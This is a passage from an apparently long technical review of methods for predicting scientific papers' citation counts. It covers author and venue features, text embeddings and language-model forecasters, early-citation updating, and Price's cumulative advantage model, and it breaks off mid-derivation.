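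The size of an author's audience is a weaker predictor. An author with many collaborators has more colleagues who know the work and might cite it, and the 2012 study found that average citations rise with the number of co-authors. But this feature alone has an R² of only 0.056. Average citations can rise steadily across thousands of papers while individual papers vary so widely around the average that the feature is nearly useless for predicting any one paper's citations.

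Self-citation could matter a lot for ordinary papers. An author who writes four papers a year and cites an older paper in half of them adds 20 citations to it in ten years, while the average paper in Yan's collection has about 13. But self-citation can't explain the papers with hundreds of citations, which account for much of the variation. It should also count most in the first year or two, before other people have had time to publish, but the author features do better at ten years (0.611) than at one (0.549). Yan's counts include self-citations, and a recount without them would be an easy way to measure their effect.

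People may also cite a paper because they recognise the name on it. Yan and colleagues suggest this as one reason for their result, but they also suggest that authors and venues may stand in for quality, or that their content features may have been too crude. The 2012 study found that authors with one very highly cited paper tend to do well with their others, and attributed this to reputation. Ability could explain it equally well, since a person who can write one excellent paper can probably write another.

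One could separate the two by looking at papers published before their author suddenly became famous, for instance by winning a major prize. The text of such a paper stays the same, so if its citations rise more than those of similar papers by other people, the cause must be the author's new fame or the attention the prize brought to the topic. Neither of Yan's studies includes such a test.

Venues raise the same difficulty, because a prestigious journal may select better papers or simply bring more readers to whatever it publishes. *Research prioritization through prediction of future impact on biomedical science* leans towards the first explanation, arguing that acceptance by a high-impact journal is itself a sign that a result may be important. That is plausible, but venue and citations would be correlated in either case.

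Audience size and self-citation are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the evidence doesn't separate the effects of ability, topic and reputation. A forecaster can often ignore this distinction, because all three lead to the same forecast for an established author who stays in the same field, though they lead to different forecasts for other authors.

### New authors, new venues and changes of field

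A first-time author has no average citations per paper, so Yan and colleagues gave new authors and new venues the minimum value of each feature, commenting that "anything has a start". This puts newcomers level with the least-cited authors in the database on the feature that matters most.

In an invented example, half the papers with the minimum value are by newcomers and later average 8 citations, while the other half are by people whose earlier papers failed and later average 2. A regression tree using only this feature will forecast 5 for all of them, too low for the newcomers and too high for the rest. This systematic error would be unfair to newcomers if anyone used the forecasts to choose between people. An extra feature that marks authors without a record would let the tree forecast 8 for newcomers and 2 for the others.

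Chung and colleagues describe a more careful rule in their supplementary information. They left missing author history as missing and used zero only where it was the true value. A new author, for example, has zero earlier papers but no average. Before fitting their models, they filled gaps in numerical features with the median from the training years, so an author with an unknown average would look typical instead of having an average of zero.

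Authors with only one or two papers cause a similar problem, because a single success can make their average look excellent. A common remedy in statistics is to pull each author's average towards the average for the field:

estimate = (n × author's average + k × field average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of earlier papers and k sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward the field average. With k = 5 and a field average of 8, an author whose only paper has 100 citations gets an estimate of 23, while one with twenty papers averaging 100 gets 82. A newcomer with no papers gets the field average of 8.

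Even with these repairs, a future star and a student who will leave research after one paper get the same author features, so only the venue, references and text can separate them. For papers by new authors, Yan's 0.418 without author features is therefore probably a better guide than the 0.786 with them. Yan and colleagues do not report errors for newcomers separately, and the overall score can be high despite large errors on newcomers' papers if most test papers have at least one established author.

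Many newcomers publish with established colleagues, so the forecast depends on how the model combines their records. Yan's tree splits papers at h-indices such as 1.756, which suggests that the feature was an average over each paper's authors. An average gives a paper by a famous professor and four new students a mediocre score. *What predicts citation counts and translational impact in headache research?*, a machine-learning study of three specialist journals, found the citation records of the first and last authors among the most important predictors. In medicine, the first author usually did most of the work and the last author usually heads the group, so using their records separately avoids averaging the professor's record with the students'.

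The minimum rule also underrates new venues. ICLR first met in 2013 and soon became one of the leading venues in machine learning, but Yan's rule would have started it at the bottom of the ranking. Chung's models ignore the name of an unfamiliar journal and rely on the other features. This is safer, but it also discards anything a human forecaster might infer from who is on the programme committee.

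Authors who change field have a long record, but part of it comes from the field they left. If a developmental biologist with an average record moved to aerospace engineering, a model that relied on past citation counts would forecast nearly seven times too many citations, based on the field averages from Radicchi and colleagues. Dividing each past count by its field average removes this error, because the biologist's record then counts as average in either field.

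It is uncertain whether authors who were cited more or less than average in their old field will remain so in a new one. If an author's past success came from ability, much of it should carry over. If it came from working on a popular topic in the old field, it should disappear, and if it came from reputation, it should depend on whether readers in the new field know the name. Without evidence, a forecaster could use the same formula as for authors with few papers, and give the old record less weight the further the author has moved.

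## Predicting from the text

Nearly every new paper has a title and an abstract, even though a first-time author has no citation record and a preprint may have no venue. The title and abstract also identify the problem the paper addresses more precisely than an author's record or a journal's name does. To use them, a forecaster has to turn the words into numbers and then learn how those numbers relate to later citations.

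### Words and topics

The simplest representation is a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs in an abstract and ignores the order. *CiMaTe* (Hirako, Sasano and Takeda, 2024) lists the 2009 bioinformatics study by Ibáñez and colleagues as an early example. A regression gives each word a weight. If, for example, it predicts the natural logarithm of the citation count and gives "genome" a weight of 0.7, each occurrence of that word multiplies the forecast by exp(0.7), or about two.

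Words such as "results" occur in nearly every abstract and reveal little about any of them. Fu and Aliferis therefore weighted words by frequency in their 2008 study. A common form of such weighting is

weight = n × ln(N / d)

where n is how often the word occurs in the abstract, N is the number of abstracts in the collection and d is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 abstracts, a word that occurs three times in one of them gets a weight of 13.8 if only 100 abstracts contain it, and 0.3 if 9,000 do.

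A bag of words treats "tumour" and "cancer" as unrelated, and many words are too rare for a regression to learn a reliable weight. Topic models, such as the one behind Yan's 100 topics, help with both problems but lose detail. They represent two papers on the same topic almost identically, even if one uses a technique that is spreading and the other uses one that is falling out of use.

### Embeddings

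An embedding is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that a neural network computes from a text. The individual numbers usually mean nothing to a reader, but texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Abstracts about tumours and cancers, for example, get similar lists even if they share few words. The network learns to do this in training. The network behind the original Specter embeddings learned to give two papers similar lists if one cited the other.

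To make a forecast, a researcher computes the embeddings of older papers, fits a regression that predicts their citation counts from those embeddings, and applies it to the embedding of the new paper. For the regression, *PreScience* uses XGBoost, a program that builds many small regression trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The forecast for a new paper depends largely on how often papers with similar texts were cited.

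The choice of embedding clearly affects forecast accuracy. *PreScience* compares three embeddings of the same titles and abstracts by the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.38 with GTR, 0.42 with Specter2, which is designed for scientific papers, and 0.46 with GRIT, which comes from a language model with seven billion parameters.

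### Training or asking a language model

Fine-tuning adjusts the language model itself, whereas the regression leaves the embedding network unchanged. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3, an open model with eight billion parameters, on about 12,000 papers, mostly on artificial intelligence. They asked the model to rate each paper's impact between 0 and 1 from its title and abstract. A language model normally uses its internal state after the last word to predict the next word. They added a small network that converts this state into a single number, and trained it, along with a small set of extra weights inside the model, to match the papers' normalised citation scores.

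The forecasts had a mean absolute error of 0.216. Zhao and colleagues had chosen papers whose scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so forecasting 0.5 for every paper would give an error of 0.25, and the model's error was only about 14% lower. Its ranking score was 0.901, compared with about 0.44 for a random order, but this score depends only on the twenty papers at the top of the list. It is also sensitive to small changes, and was 0.849 when the prompt contained only the title and abstract.

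The easiest method is to ask a language model for a citation count without any training, but this works badly. Cao and colleagues tried it with three Qwen models. The best was typically off by a factor of five and the largest by nearly eight, compared with 2.2 for Zhao's method after training on the same data. The largest model did less badly at ranking papers. On a measure of how well forecasts separate papers with early citations from those without, where guessing scores 0.5, it scored 0.678, against 0.765 for Zhao's method. Much of the problem therefore seems to be the scale of the predicted counts, since without the training counts a model has little information about how few citations most papers get.

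Larger prompted models have the same difficulty. In *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026), GPT-4o's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.336 with two-year citation counts, compared with 0.581 for a network trained on embeddings. Giving the model related papers along with the new one can help. *Predicting The Scholarly Impact of Research Papers Using Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) reports lower errors with this method than with a plain question, especially for Gemma-7b.

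### Early work on full texts

Most of these methods stop at the abstract, because full papers are harder to obtain and much longer. McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, had the full texts of 3.8 million articles from Elsevier, as well as 48 million records from Web of Science with abstracts, authors and citations. They forecast the spread of technical terms such as "microRNA", not the citations of individual papers. Using articles up to 2003, they predicted how much more often each of 5,923 terms would appear in *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* by each year from 2004 to 2007. A growing term's score was

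score = (1 − r/f) × (1 − 1/f)

where r is a weighted average of the yearly number of articles that contained the term up to 2003, and f is the same average up to the forecast year. A term that rises from 10 articles to 40 scores 0.73, and one that fails to grow scores 0.

For each term, the system collected the articles with that term in the title or abstract and labelled every sentence by its role, such as stating an aim, describing background or contrasting the work with other research. McKeown and colleagues expected a new idea to appear first in statements of aims, then in comparisons with rival ideas, and finally in background sections once most researchers had accepted it. The system also extracted names of methods, genes and datasets, and estimated whether authors cited earlier work approvingly or critically. A logistic regression combined these features into a forecast.

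The text features predicted better than the metadata, even when the metadata came from all 48 million records. The metadata covered the number of authors, institutions and venues using a term and the networks between them. The difference in rank correlation was statistically significant for every forecast year except 2005. The most useful text features tracked how mentions of methods, genes and the like changed from year to year, while plain sequences of words made no significant difference in early trials. Some metadata also predicted well, especially simple counts of the papers, people and institutions that had taken up a term. McKeown and colleagues called the value of full text for predicting a paper's own citations an open question.

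*CiMaTe* predicts citations from a paper's text using BERT, an earlier language model that accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Hirako and colleagues therefore ran each section through BERT separately, with its heading, and combined the results with another small network. They forecast how many citations a preprint would have one year after it appeared, and tested the method on twelve months of papers, roughly 450 a month in computational linguistics and 260 a month in biology.

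| Text used | Linguistics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| First 512 tokens of the main text | 0.385 | 0.384 |
| Start of every section | 0.436 | 0.409 |
| Up to eight pieces of every section | 0.432 | 0.407 |

The figures are rank correlations. Including the main text clearly improves the predictions, but using more of each section works no better than using only its opening. The improvement may therefore come mostly from fuller information about a paper's subject, with little from its detailed evidence. Hirako and colleagues left out authors and venues, so their experiment doesn't show whether the main text would improve a forecast that already used them.

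### Why text looked weaker in earlier studies

These results seem to conflict with Yan's, where content features alone had an R² of only 0.10 to 0.16. Part of the reason is that Yan and colleagues reduced the text to two numbers, the popularity and diversity of a paper's topics. An embedding also preserves which topics they are and how the paper combines them, so a regression can learn that papers in one small area are cited much more than those in neighbouring areas.

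The studies also differed in the predictors they compared with the text. Yan's study, which covered all of computer science, used the authors' average past citations and the rank of the venue. The 2016 study used information about a term, which has no author with a track record. *CiMaTe* compared the text with no other predictors.

The targets differ as well. Yan's scores depend heavily on a few highly cited papers, where an author's reputation may matter most. A rank correlation gives as much weight to separating papers with two citations from papers with six as it does to ranking the highly cited ones, and a paper's subject may be enough to separate those with few citations. A fair comparison needs to test modern embeddings and author records on the same papers, with the same target.

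### PreScience

*PreScience* comes close to such a comparison, although it has no venue features. It contains about 98,000 papers on artificial intelligence from the preprint server arXiv. Papers from October 2023 to September 2024 are used for training, and papers from the following year for testing. The target is the number of citations a paper receives in its first twelve months.

The benchmark divides the features into three families. The target text is the embedding of the paper's title and abstract. The context text consists of embeddings of the authors' earlier papers and of the paper's influential references, the few works that a Semantic Scholar program identifies as central to it. The bibliometric features are the authors' h-indices, publication counts and citation totals, the team size, and the citation counts of the influential references.

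| Features | Mean absolute error | Correlation with raw counts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target text | 4.67 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Bibliometrics | 4.79 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Target and context text | 4.58 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| All three families | 4.52 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Best program found by an AI agent | 4.31 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Once the model has both kinds of text, the bibliometric features raise the rank correlation by only 0.01. Authors may still matter, because the embeddings of their earlier papers already contain a lot of information about who they are and what they work on.

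The result in the last row came from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, which had twelve hours to write prediction programs and test them on 1,000 papers from the training period. Its best program was still an XGBoost regression, which combined embeddings of the paper and its references with 28 numbers, including title length, publication month and the similarity between the paper and its references. The correlation with raw counts improved most.

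An error of 4.31 citations is large for papers that average 5.77 citations in their first year. Forecasting zero for every paper would give an error of about 5.77, and the best program's error is only about a quarter lower. Forecasting the median for every paper would be a harder baseline to beat, but *PreScience* doesn't report its error.

### LLM4Impact

*LLM4Impact*, by Cao and colleagues, makes predictions in many fields, up to five years ahead. It processes each new paper with three models. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific writing, computes an embedding of the title and abstract. A second network encodes the paper's surroundings: its references, the works they cite, its authors, their institutions and the venue. The third model, a language model (Qwen2.5-7B in the main version), receives ten lists of numbers that summarise these surroundings, followed by the title and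 abstract.

The system then weights each part according to the field and publication date. A last step, called calibration, rescales the forecast because similar papers get more citations in some fields and years than in others.

Cao and colleagues trained the system on 800,000 papers from 2005 to 2017. They tested it on 400,000 other papers from those years and 500,000 from 2018 to 2020. The table shows the root-mean-square error on log counts, averaged over the five yearly horizons.

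| Method | 2005–2017 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| SciBERT alone | 0.839 | 0.904 |
| Zhao's method | 0.790 | 0.844 |
| LLM4Impact | 0.710 | 0.786 |
| LLM4Impact without the language model | 0.799 | 0.888 |
| LLM4Impact without the network of surroundings | 0.757 | 0.819 |
| LLM4Impact without calibration | 0.778 | 0.868 |

On the earlier papers, the full system lowers the typical error from a factor of 2.2 with Zhao's method to a factor of 2.0. Removing the language model increases the error most, but removing calibration, which accounts for the usual citation level for a field and year, increases it almost as much. Feeding the surroundings into the language model reduces the error by only 0.003, a very small difference that is statistically significant because the test set is so large.

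Cao and colleagues also tested which cues the forecasts depend on. They took 20 computer-science papers and changed the authors, the publication year, the venue or the highly cited references, one at a time, leaving the text unchanged. Changing the venue had the largest effect in all the models they tried, and changing the authors had a much smaller one.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Yan's, in which author features mattered most, because the two tests measure different things. Yan and colleagues removed the author features and refitted the model, while Cao and colleagues kept the model fixed and gave it altered papers. If the venue, references and abstract already indicate what kind of group wrote a paper, replacing the names will change the prediction little. Cao's result also doesn't show whether better venues bring papers more citations or only select better papers. It comes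 from 20 papers in one field, so the cues could easily rank differently elsewhere.

In a second test on the same papers, Cao and colleagues altered the abstract instead. The table shows the average change in the predicted five-year citation count for the main version and a smaller one with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Change to the abstract | Main version | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in random order | −1.3 | +15.7 |
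| First sentence only | −48.3 | −118.6 |
| Generic text | −58.5 | −105.6 |
| Another paper's abstract | −35.4 | −94.3 |

The content of the abstract clearly affects the forecast, while the order of its sentences hardly matters in the main version. It is less clear what kind of content matters. The first sentence of an abstract often names the subject, so the large drop when the other sentences are removed might mean that the model also uses the methods and results. Or the model may simply handle one-sentence abstracts poorly, since its training data would have included few of them.

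### When fashions change

A model trained on text learns which subjects attracted citations in the past, which works as long as the same subjects stay popular. Longer forecasts require older training data, since five-year citation counts exist only for papers that are at least five years old. In early 2018, no such paper could have been about the transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models rely on. A model trained then would probably have treated the first transformer papers like older work on machine translation.

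Forecasting directly which topics will become fashionable is difficult too. *PreScience* tests simple methods for predicting how much each of 202 topics in artificial intelligence will gain or lose as a share of all papers from one year to the next. The best method, which adds up the h-indices of the people working on each topic, had an R² of 0.17. Extending each topic's recent trend in a straight line gave 0.15. Adding up each topic's citations gave the highest correlation, 0.61, but an R² of −2.37. It predicted fairly well which topics would gain more than others, but its estimates of the amounts were so far off that forecasting the average change for every topic would have been more accurate. More elaborate methods might do better, especially with more than one year of history.

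Changing fashions should affect forecasts most in fast-moving fields. In Cao's data, error rose most in computer science between the two test periods, by 0.13, and hardly at all in history. But part of this increase could come from a general rise in citation counts, which makes forecasts too low even if the popular subjects stay the same. Li and Jacobson, who measured only whether their forecasts put papers in the right order, found that those for computer science held up well from year to year.

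*LLM4Impact* and *PreScience* probably make prediction look easier than it is. The training papers in *LLM4Impact* go up to 2017, so their five-year counts include citations from as late as 2022, but the test papers begin in 2018. The model could therefore learn which subjects remained popular after the test papers came out, which a real forecaster could not know. *PreScience* has a similar overlap of up to a year. *CiMaTe* avoids this by training only on what was known when each test paper appeared.

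### Style, prestige and unverified claims

Abstracts are partly advertisements, and a model that relies on them can respond to promotional language. One of the prompts that Zhao and colleagues tried even suggested that the model consider "the claim of state-of-the-art", which any author can add. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) points out that scoring papers from their abstracts can detect claims of originality but can't verify them. It also describes an experiment by Kaneko (2026) in which three language models rated papers higher when only the abstract was changed. Those were reviewer-style ratings, and citation forecasts may be harder to influence. But if highly cited papers tend to have bolder abstracts, training on citations will reward boldness too. Zhao and colleagues warn authors against embellishing their abstracts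 to raise their scores.

Removing the authors' names doesn't remove all signs of prestige. An abstract that describes training a model on thousands of processors probably comes from a large company or a rich laboratory. Zhao and colleagues, who compare their method to double-blind review, applied it to the titles and abstracts of more than 500 computer-science articles from 2024. Among the 5% of articles with the highest forecasts, the average forecast was 0.832 for the top quarter of journals and 0.676 for the bottom quarter. Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that the method works. It may be, if better journals publish better papers, but those journals may also prefer popular subjects and polished English. The comparison uses the journals' standing rather than the articles' later citations, so it can't separate these explanations.

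One could test whether style affects the predictions by rewriting abstracts in plainer or bolder language while keeping the subject and results the same. Cao's test comes closest, but it reorders sentences without removing any boastful wording.

The most basic limitation is that an abstract doesn't show whether the result is right. Suppose two papers report the same 20% improvement on the same problem, but one improvement comes from a programming error. Their abstracts could be nearly identical, and so would the forecasts. The error may hardly affect the accuracy of a one-year forecast, because researchers can cite the faulty paper before anyone finds the mistake, but it could matter a great deal over ten years, since people are likely to stop using a method that fails when they try it. The full paper might contain signs of the error, but a model that predicts just as well from the opening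 of each section as from the full text is probably not using them.

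## Updating on the first citations and other early attention

A paper's first citations show that other researchers have read it and found something to use or correct, which a forecaster can't learn from the abstract. After two or three years, a forecaster who knows the citation count learns little more from most of the features that were available at publication.

### Multiplying the early count

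The simplest method multiplies the early count by a growth factor learned from older papers. Szabo and Huberman (2008), in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, used it for YouTube videos and for stories on Digg, a site where users voted for links. When they plotted the logarithm of each item's early count against the logarithm of its count after 30 days, most of the points lay around a straight line with a slope of 1:

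ln(later count) = ln(early count) + ln(growth factor) + noise

In an invented example, a new paper has 12 citations after two years, and a forecaster wants to predict its ten-year count using three older papers from the same field. A real forecast would use thousands of papers.

| Older paper | Two years | Ten years | Growth factor | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.693 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 4 | 1.386 |
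| C | 3 | 24 | 8 | 2.079 |

The logarithms have an average of 1.386 and a standard deviation of 0.693. Adding the average to the logarithm of 12 (2.485) gives 3.871, which converts back to a median forecast of 48 citations. If the noise follows a bell curve, about two thirds of such papers will end up with between half and double the median, or 24 to 96 citations. The usual correction, adding half the variance (0.240) to 3.871 before converting back, gives a mean of 61.

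A paper without early citations needs a different formula. *Improving the Effectiveness of Content Popularity Prediction Methods using Time Series Trends* (2014) gives a version that multiplies log(1 + count) by a fitted number instead of adding a constant. This works for counts of zero, but it forecasts zero for every item that starts with zero. Adding a constant as well would avoid this.

A slope of 1 means that a paper with twice as many early citations gets twice the forecast. This overstates the difference when the record is very short, since one or two early citations may be luck. *Predicting publication long-term impact through a combination of early citations* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Felici, 2019) estimates the slope from data. It uses about 123,000 Italian publications from 2004 to 2006 and forecasts each one's citations after nine years from its early citations and its journal's impact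 factor. In chemical engineering, the slope was 0.58 for citations up to the end of the publication year, 0.88 one year later and 0.99 two years later. Doubling the early count (after adding one) therefore raised the forecast by 50%, 84% and 98%, so a slope of 1 is a good approximation after two years.

### How closely early and late counts agree

The correlation between early and late citation counts rises steeply in the first few years after publication. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman, 2015) describes a study by Jian Wang (2013) that followed all the 1980 publications in Web of Science for 31 years. The rank correlation with the final count was 0.27 in the first year and 0.76 in the third. *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations* (Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo, 2025) reports a similar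 rise for 293,538 Italian publications from 2010 to 2012. Field-normalised citations after eleven years had a correlation of 0.39 with those from the publication year and 0.72 with those after two years. These correlations are all somewhat inflated because the later count includes the earlier one.

Early forecasts are more accurate in some fields than others, mainly because some fields collect citations faster. In the 2019 study by Abramo and colleagues, forecasts made after three years had an average R² for log citations of 0.85 in clinical medicine, 0.82 in physics, 0.77 in engineering and 0.72 in mathematics. Szabo and Huberman found the same effect over hours and days. About two hours of votes on a Digg story gave as accurate a forecast as ten days of views on a YouTube video, because stories soon went out of date and stopped collecting votes, while people kept finding and watching older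 videos.

The scale used to measure citations can affect a forecast's R² more than the research field does. For 308 neuroimaging papers, the three-year forecast had an R² of 0.92 on a logarithmic scale but only 0.33 on counts divided by the field average. A few papers with very large errors could explain the gap, since logarithms shrink such errors.

### Why the most cited papers are harder

These correlations cover papers ranging from uncited to thousands of citations, and across that range even a rough early count puts most pairs in the right order. Early counts separate highly cited papers less well, because the logarithms of those papers' final counts differ much less, while luck affects their early counts just as much. If the logarithms of early and late counts follow bell curves with an overall correlation of 0.72, the correlation is only about 0.39 among the 10% of papers that end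 up most cited, and about 0.31 among the top 1%.

Papers with many early citations are the easiest to forecast. Abramo and colleagues divided papers with at least one citation after three years into four groups by their early counts. R² on log counts was 0.76 in the most cited group and between 0.11 and 0.24 in the others. The most cited group covers a much wider range of counts, which raises its R², but its forecasts also had smaller percentage errors. On field-normalised counts, the median error was 24% for the tenth of papers with the most early citations and 52% for the tenth with the fewest.

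A paper that is highly cited early will therefore probably remain so. Finding all the papers that will eventually be highly cited is harder, because some have ordinary citation counts at first.

### Adding other features to three years of citations

Li and Tong (2015), in *The Child is Father of the Man*, tested how much other features improve a forecast that already uses three years of citations. Their system, iBall, predicts a computer-science paper's ten-year citation count from its citations in each of the first three years. They used about 509,000 papers published up to 2000 and tested the forecasts on the most recent tenth of them. Adding features such as topics and authors barely reduced the error.

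More surprisingly, Li and Tong's linear models did worse than using the three-year total as the forecast, which assumes that no paper is cited after its third year. Non-linear models, which base a forecast on training papers with similar early records, did better than both. A linear model could reproduce the three-year total by giving each year a weight of 1, so the weights it learned from older papers may have suited the newer ones badly. Li and Tong also rescaled the ten-year counts to run from 0 to 7. If they used logarithms, a linear function of the raw early counts would fit poorly, which could also explain the result.

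In their 2019 results from Italy, Abramo and colleagues found that a linear model fitted well with logarithms on both sides, and that quadratic regressions and decision trees brought no significant improvement. Choosing the right scale may therefore matter more to a forecaster than using a complicated model.

### What the journal adds

After only one year, the journal's impact factor is still useful. Stegehuis and colleagues combined it with early citations to forecast the range of likely outcomes. They used 56,207 physics papers from 1984, counted citations up to the end of 1985 as early, and forecast the citations from 1986 to 2013. Their formula is

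q(p) = C × IF^β × (c + 0.5)^γ

where IF is the impact factor, c is the early count, and q(p) is the quantile, the number of citations that a share p of similar papers will not exceed. The added 0.5 allows for papers without early citations. Stegehuis and colleagues fitted C, β and γ separately for each quantile, using a penalty that treats high and low forecasts differently. For the 90% quantile, forecasting too low costs nine times as much as forecasting too high by the same amount on the log scale, which pushes the forecast up until about 90% of outcomes lie below it.

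The combined model fitted better than either predictor alone. For example, a model with only the impact factor overestimated the median for uncited papers in good journals and underestimated it for papers in the same journals with five early citations. Both exponents were smaller for the higher quantiles, so the early count and the journal are less informative about how many citations a paper could reach than about its typical outcome.

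Stegehuis and colleagues also tested whether the formula would work for later papers. They fitted it to physics papers from 1990 and applied it to papers from 2000, using ten years of citations for each group. About 43% of the newer papers fell below their forecast median, rather than the expected 50%, because citation counts had risen between the two years. Dividing all the counts and impact factors by their averages removed the error, but converting such a forecast back into citations requires forecasting the average too.

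The journal soon contributes less to the prediction. In chemical engineering, the weight of the normalised impact factor in the 2019 study fell from 0.475 in the publication year to 0.174 after one year and 0.024 after two. By then, the paper's citations already reflect whatever advantage the journal gave it. The impact factor also doesn't help predict citations for papers still uncited after three years, for which its R² was at most 0.005.

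A badly chosen combination of citations and journal metrics can make predictions worse. Italy's national research assessment for 2011 to 2014 combined the two using its own weights. Abramo and colleagues cite an analysis by two members of the group, which found that the combined score predicted later impact less well than the citation count alone.

### Who the first citers are

Singh, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Impact of Early Citers on Long-Term Scientific Impact*, found signs that early citations from prominent researchers can be followed by fewer later citations than those from less prominent ones. They studied about 949,000 computer-science papers with at least one citation in the first two years. For each early citing paper, they took the publication count of its most-published author, then averaged these counts over all the early papers citing the same work. When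 the average was below 21, papers with a higher average tended to receive more citations later. Above 21, they tended to receive fewer, and this negative relationship grew stronger with time.

Singh and colleagues suggest "attention stealing", in which later researchers cite a famous author's paper instead of the original paper it cites. The effect was strongest when the prominent citers had previously co-authored work with the original paper's authors. In one of their examples, two papers each had 13 early citations. The paper whose early citers averaged 19 publications later reached 79 citations, while the one whose early citers averaged 37 publications reached 34.

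These examples illustrate the idea but don't test it, and averaging alone could produce a similar pattern. An average over one or two early citations can easily be very low or very high, while an average over thirty will usually be near the middle. Papers with few early citations also tend to have few later ones, so the later count would rise towards the middle of the scale and fall beyond it even if the identity of the citers had no effect.

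Singh and colleagues ran a better test, adding the citers' publication counts, citation counts and closeness to the authors to a forecast that already used the early count. The forecast's correlation with actual citations rose from 0.86 to 0.97 at three years and from 0.65 to 0.82 at nine. These are large gains, but the starting model seems weak. In the 2025 Italian data, the two-year count alone has a correlation of 0.98 with the three-year count, so a model that uses the two-year count should do better than 0.86 at three years. Information about the citers may well improve forecasts, but probably by less than it did here.

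### How the citing papers discuss the work

A citing paper may mention an earlier work once in a list or discuss it at length. Singh, Patidar and colleagues measured this difference in two ways in *The Role Of Citation Context In Predicting Long-Term Citation Profiles* (2015), using 26 million passages from computer-science papers. The first measure is the average number of times a citing paper mentions the work. The second is the average number of words in the sentences that mention it, with each sentence's words divided equally among the works it cites. For example, an 11-word sentence that cites two papers gives each 5.5 words.

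Adding the two measures together to a model that already used the two-year citation count reduced the mean squared error by 25% for five-year forecasts and 17% for nine-year forecasts. In one example, two papers each had four early citations. The paper that citing papers mentioned an average of 1.75 times eventually had 140 citations, and the one they mentioned an average of once had 47.

Repeated mentions may mean that researchers are building on a work and not just acknowledging it. However, neither measure separates praise from criticism. The measures also no longer helped in the 2017 study, where Singh and colleagues' forecasts improved slightly when they removed these measures from a model that also had information about the citers.

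### Readers and social media

People usually save a paper before they cite it, so reader counts can give an earlier signal than citations. Mendeley, a program for storing and organising references, reports how many of its users have saved each paper. A 2025 study by Abramo and colleagues put these reader counts and early citations into the same model, along with the impact factor, the number of authors and other features. In the publication year, readers had a slightly larger weight than citations (0.28 against 0.24). After two years the weights were 0.19 for readers and 0.72 for citations, and after six years they were 0.07 and 0.98. Reader counts therefore add information beyond citation counts, mostly in the first year or two, although the weights don't show how much they improve accuracy.

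Attention on social media is harder to interpret. For *Early Indicators of Scientific Impact* (2020), Akella, Alhoori and colleagues collected online attention to 12,374 articles from 2015 and counted their citations in 2017. Their best model was right 77.5% of the time about whether an article had more than the median of eight citations, while answering "no" for every article would have been right 53% of the time. Mendeley readership was the most important feature in the models that forecast the number of citations. The number of tweets had a negative weight, but the number of Twitter users named in those tweets had a positive weight of nearly the same size, so the negative weight isn't evidence that tweets discourage readers.

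The study did not include early citations among its features, so it leaves open whether online attention adds any predictive power to them. Something also seems wrong with its longer forecasts. R² fell from 0.44 for citations up to 2017 to almost zero for citations up to 2020, and even Mendeley reader counts lost all their predictive power. This is hard to believe, because the 2020 counts include the citations up to 2017. Matching the 2020 counts to the wrong articles would produce such a result.

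### How long to wait

Waiting makes a forecast more accurate, but each extra year helps less than the one before. The table shows R² for log citations after nine years in the 2019 study. For the 2025 study, it shows how much the typical error in predicting eleven-year impact fell compared with a forecast made at the end of the publication year.

| Full years after the publication year | R², 2019 study | Reduction in error, 2025 study |
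|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | – |
| 1 | 0.55 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 47% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.94 | 62% |

Three years of citations is a reasonable minimum for decisions about single papers, and Abramo and colleagues recommend the same window. A fourth year would raise R² by only about 0.06. Slow fields such as mathematics and much of engineering need at least one year more. In chemical engineering, R² was 0.79 after three years and 0.88 after four. Even the three-year forecasts had a median error of 40% on field-normalised counts, which may be too much for a hiring committee.

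A funder that has to decide after one year should combine citations with the journal's impact factor and reader counts, and use the forecasts only to compare large groups of papers. Someone has to read the papers that are still uncited after three years, about 14% of the Italian collection, because neither their citations nor their journals show which of them will succeed.

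## Modelling ageing and cumulative advantage

A forecaster can multiply an early citation count by a growth factor without knowing why papers gain citations. To build a mechanistic model, the forecaster instead assumes a rule for how authors choose what to cite, derives the citation trajectory it implies, and fits that trajectory to a paper's record so far. If the rule is right, a few years of data should be enough to forecast several decades.

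### Price's rule

In Derek de Solla Price's model, from *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), papers appear one at a time, and each cites m earlier papers. The chance that a reference goes to paper i, which already has cᵢ citations, is

P(i) = (cᵢ + c₀) / Σⱼ (cⱼ + c₀)

The constant c₀ gives every paper a head start, without which an uncited paper could never get its first citation. Price set it to 1, as if publication itself counted as a citation. The head start hardly matters for papers with many citations, so one with twice as many citations as another is about twice as likely to get the next one.

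Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, explain how authors can follow this rule by copying references, without looking up any citation counts. Suppose authors choose a share p of their references at random from the literature. For each of the rest, they pick a random paper and copy one of its references. A paper appears in as many reference lists as it has citations, so its chance of being copied is proportional to its citation count. The result is Price's rule with c₀ = mp/(1 − p). If authors copy half their references, c₀ equals m.

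Some of this copying is literal. Wang and Barabási describe a study of misprinted references in which the same typing error appeared in 78 references to one well-known paper. Few authors would make the same mistake independently, so most of the 78 references were probably copied from other reference lists.

The rule leads to a heavy-tailed distribution. When the literature contains N papers, they have an average of about m citations each, so the sum in the denominator is N(m + c₀). Each new paper makes m references, and a paper with c citations can therefore expect to gain

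dc/dN = m(c + c₀) / (N(m + c₀))

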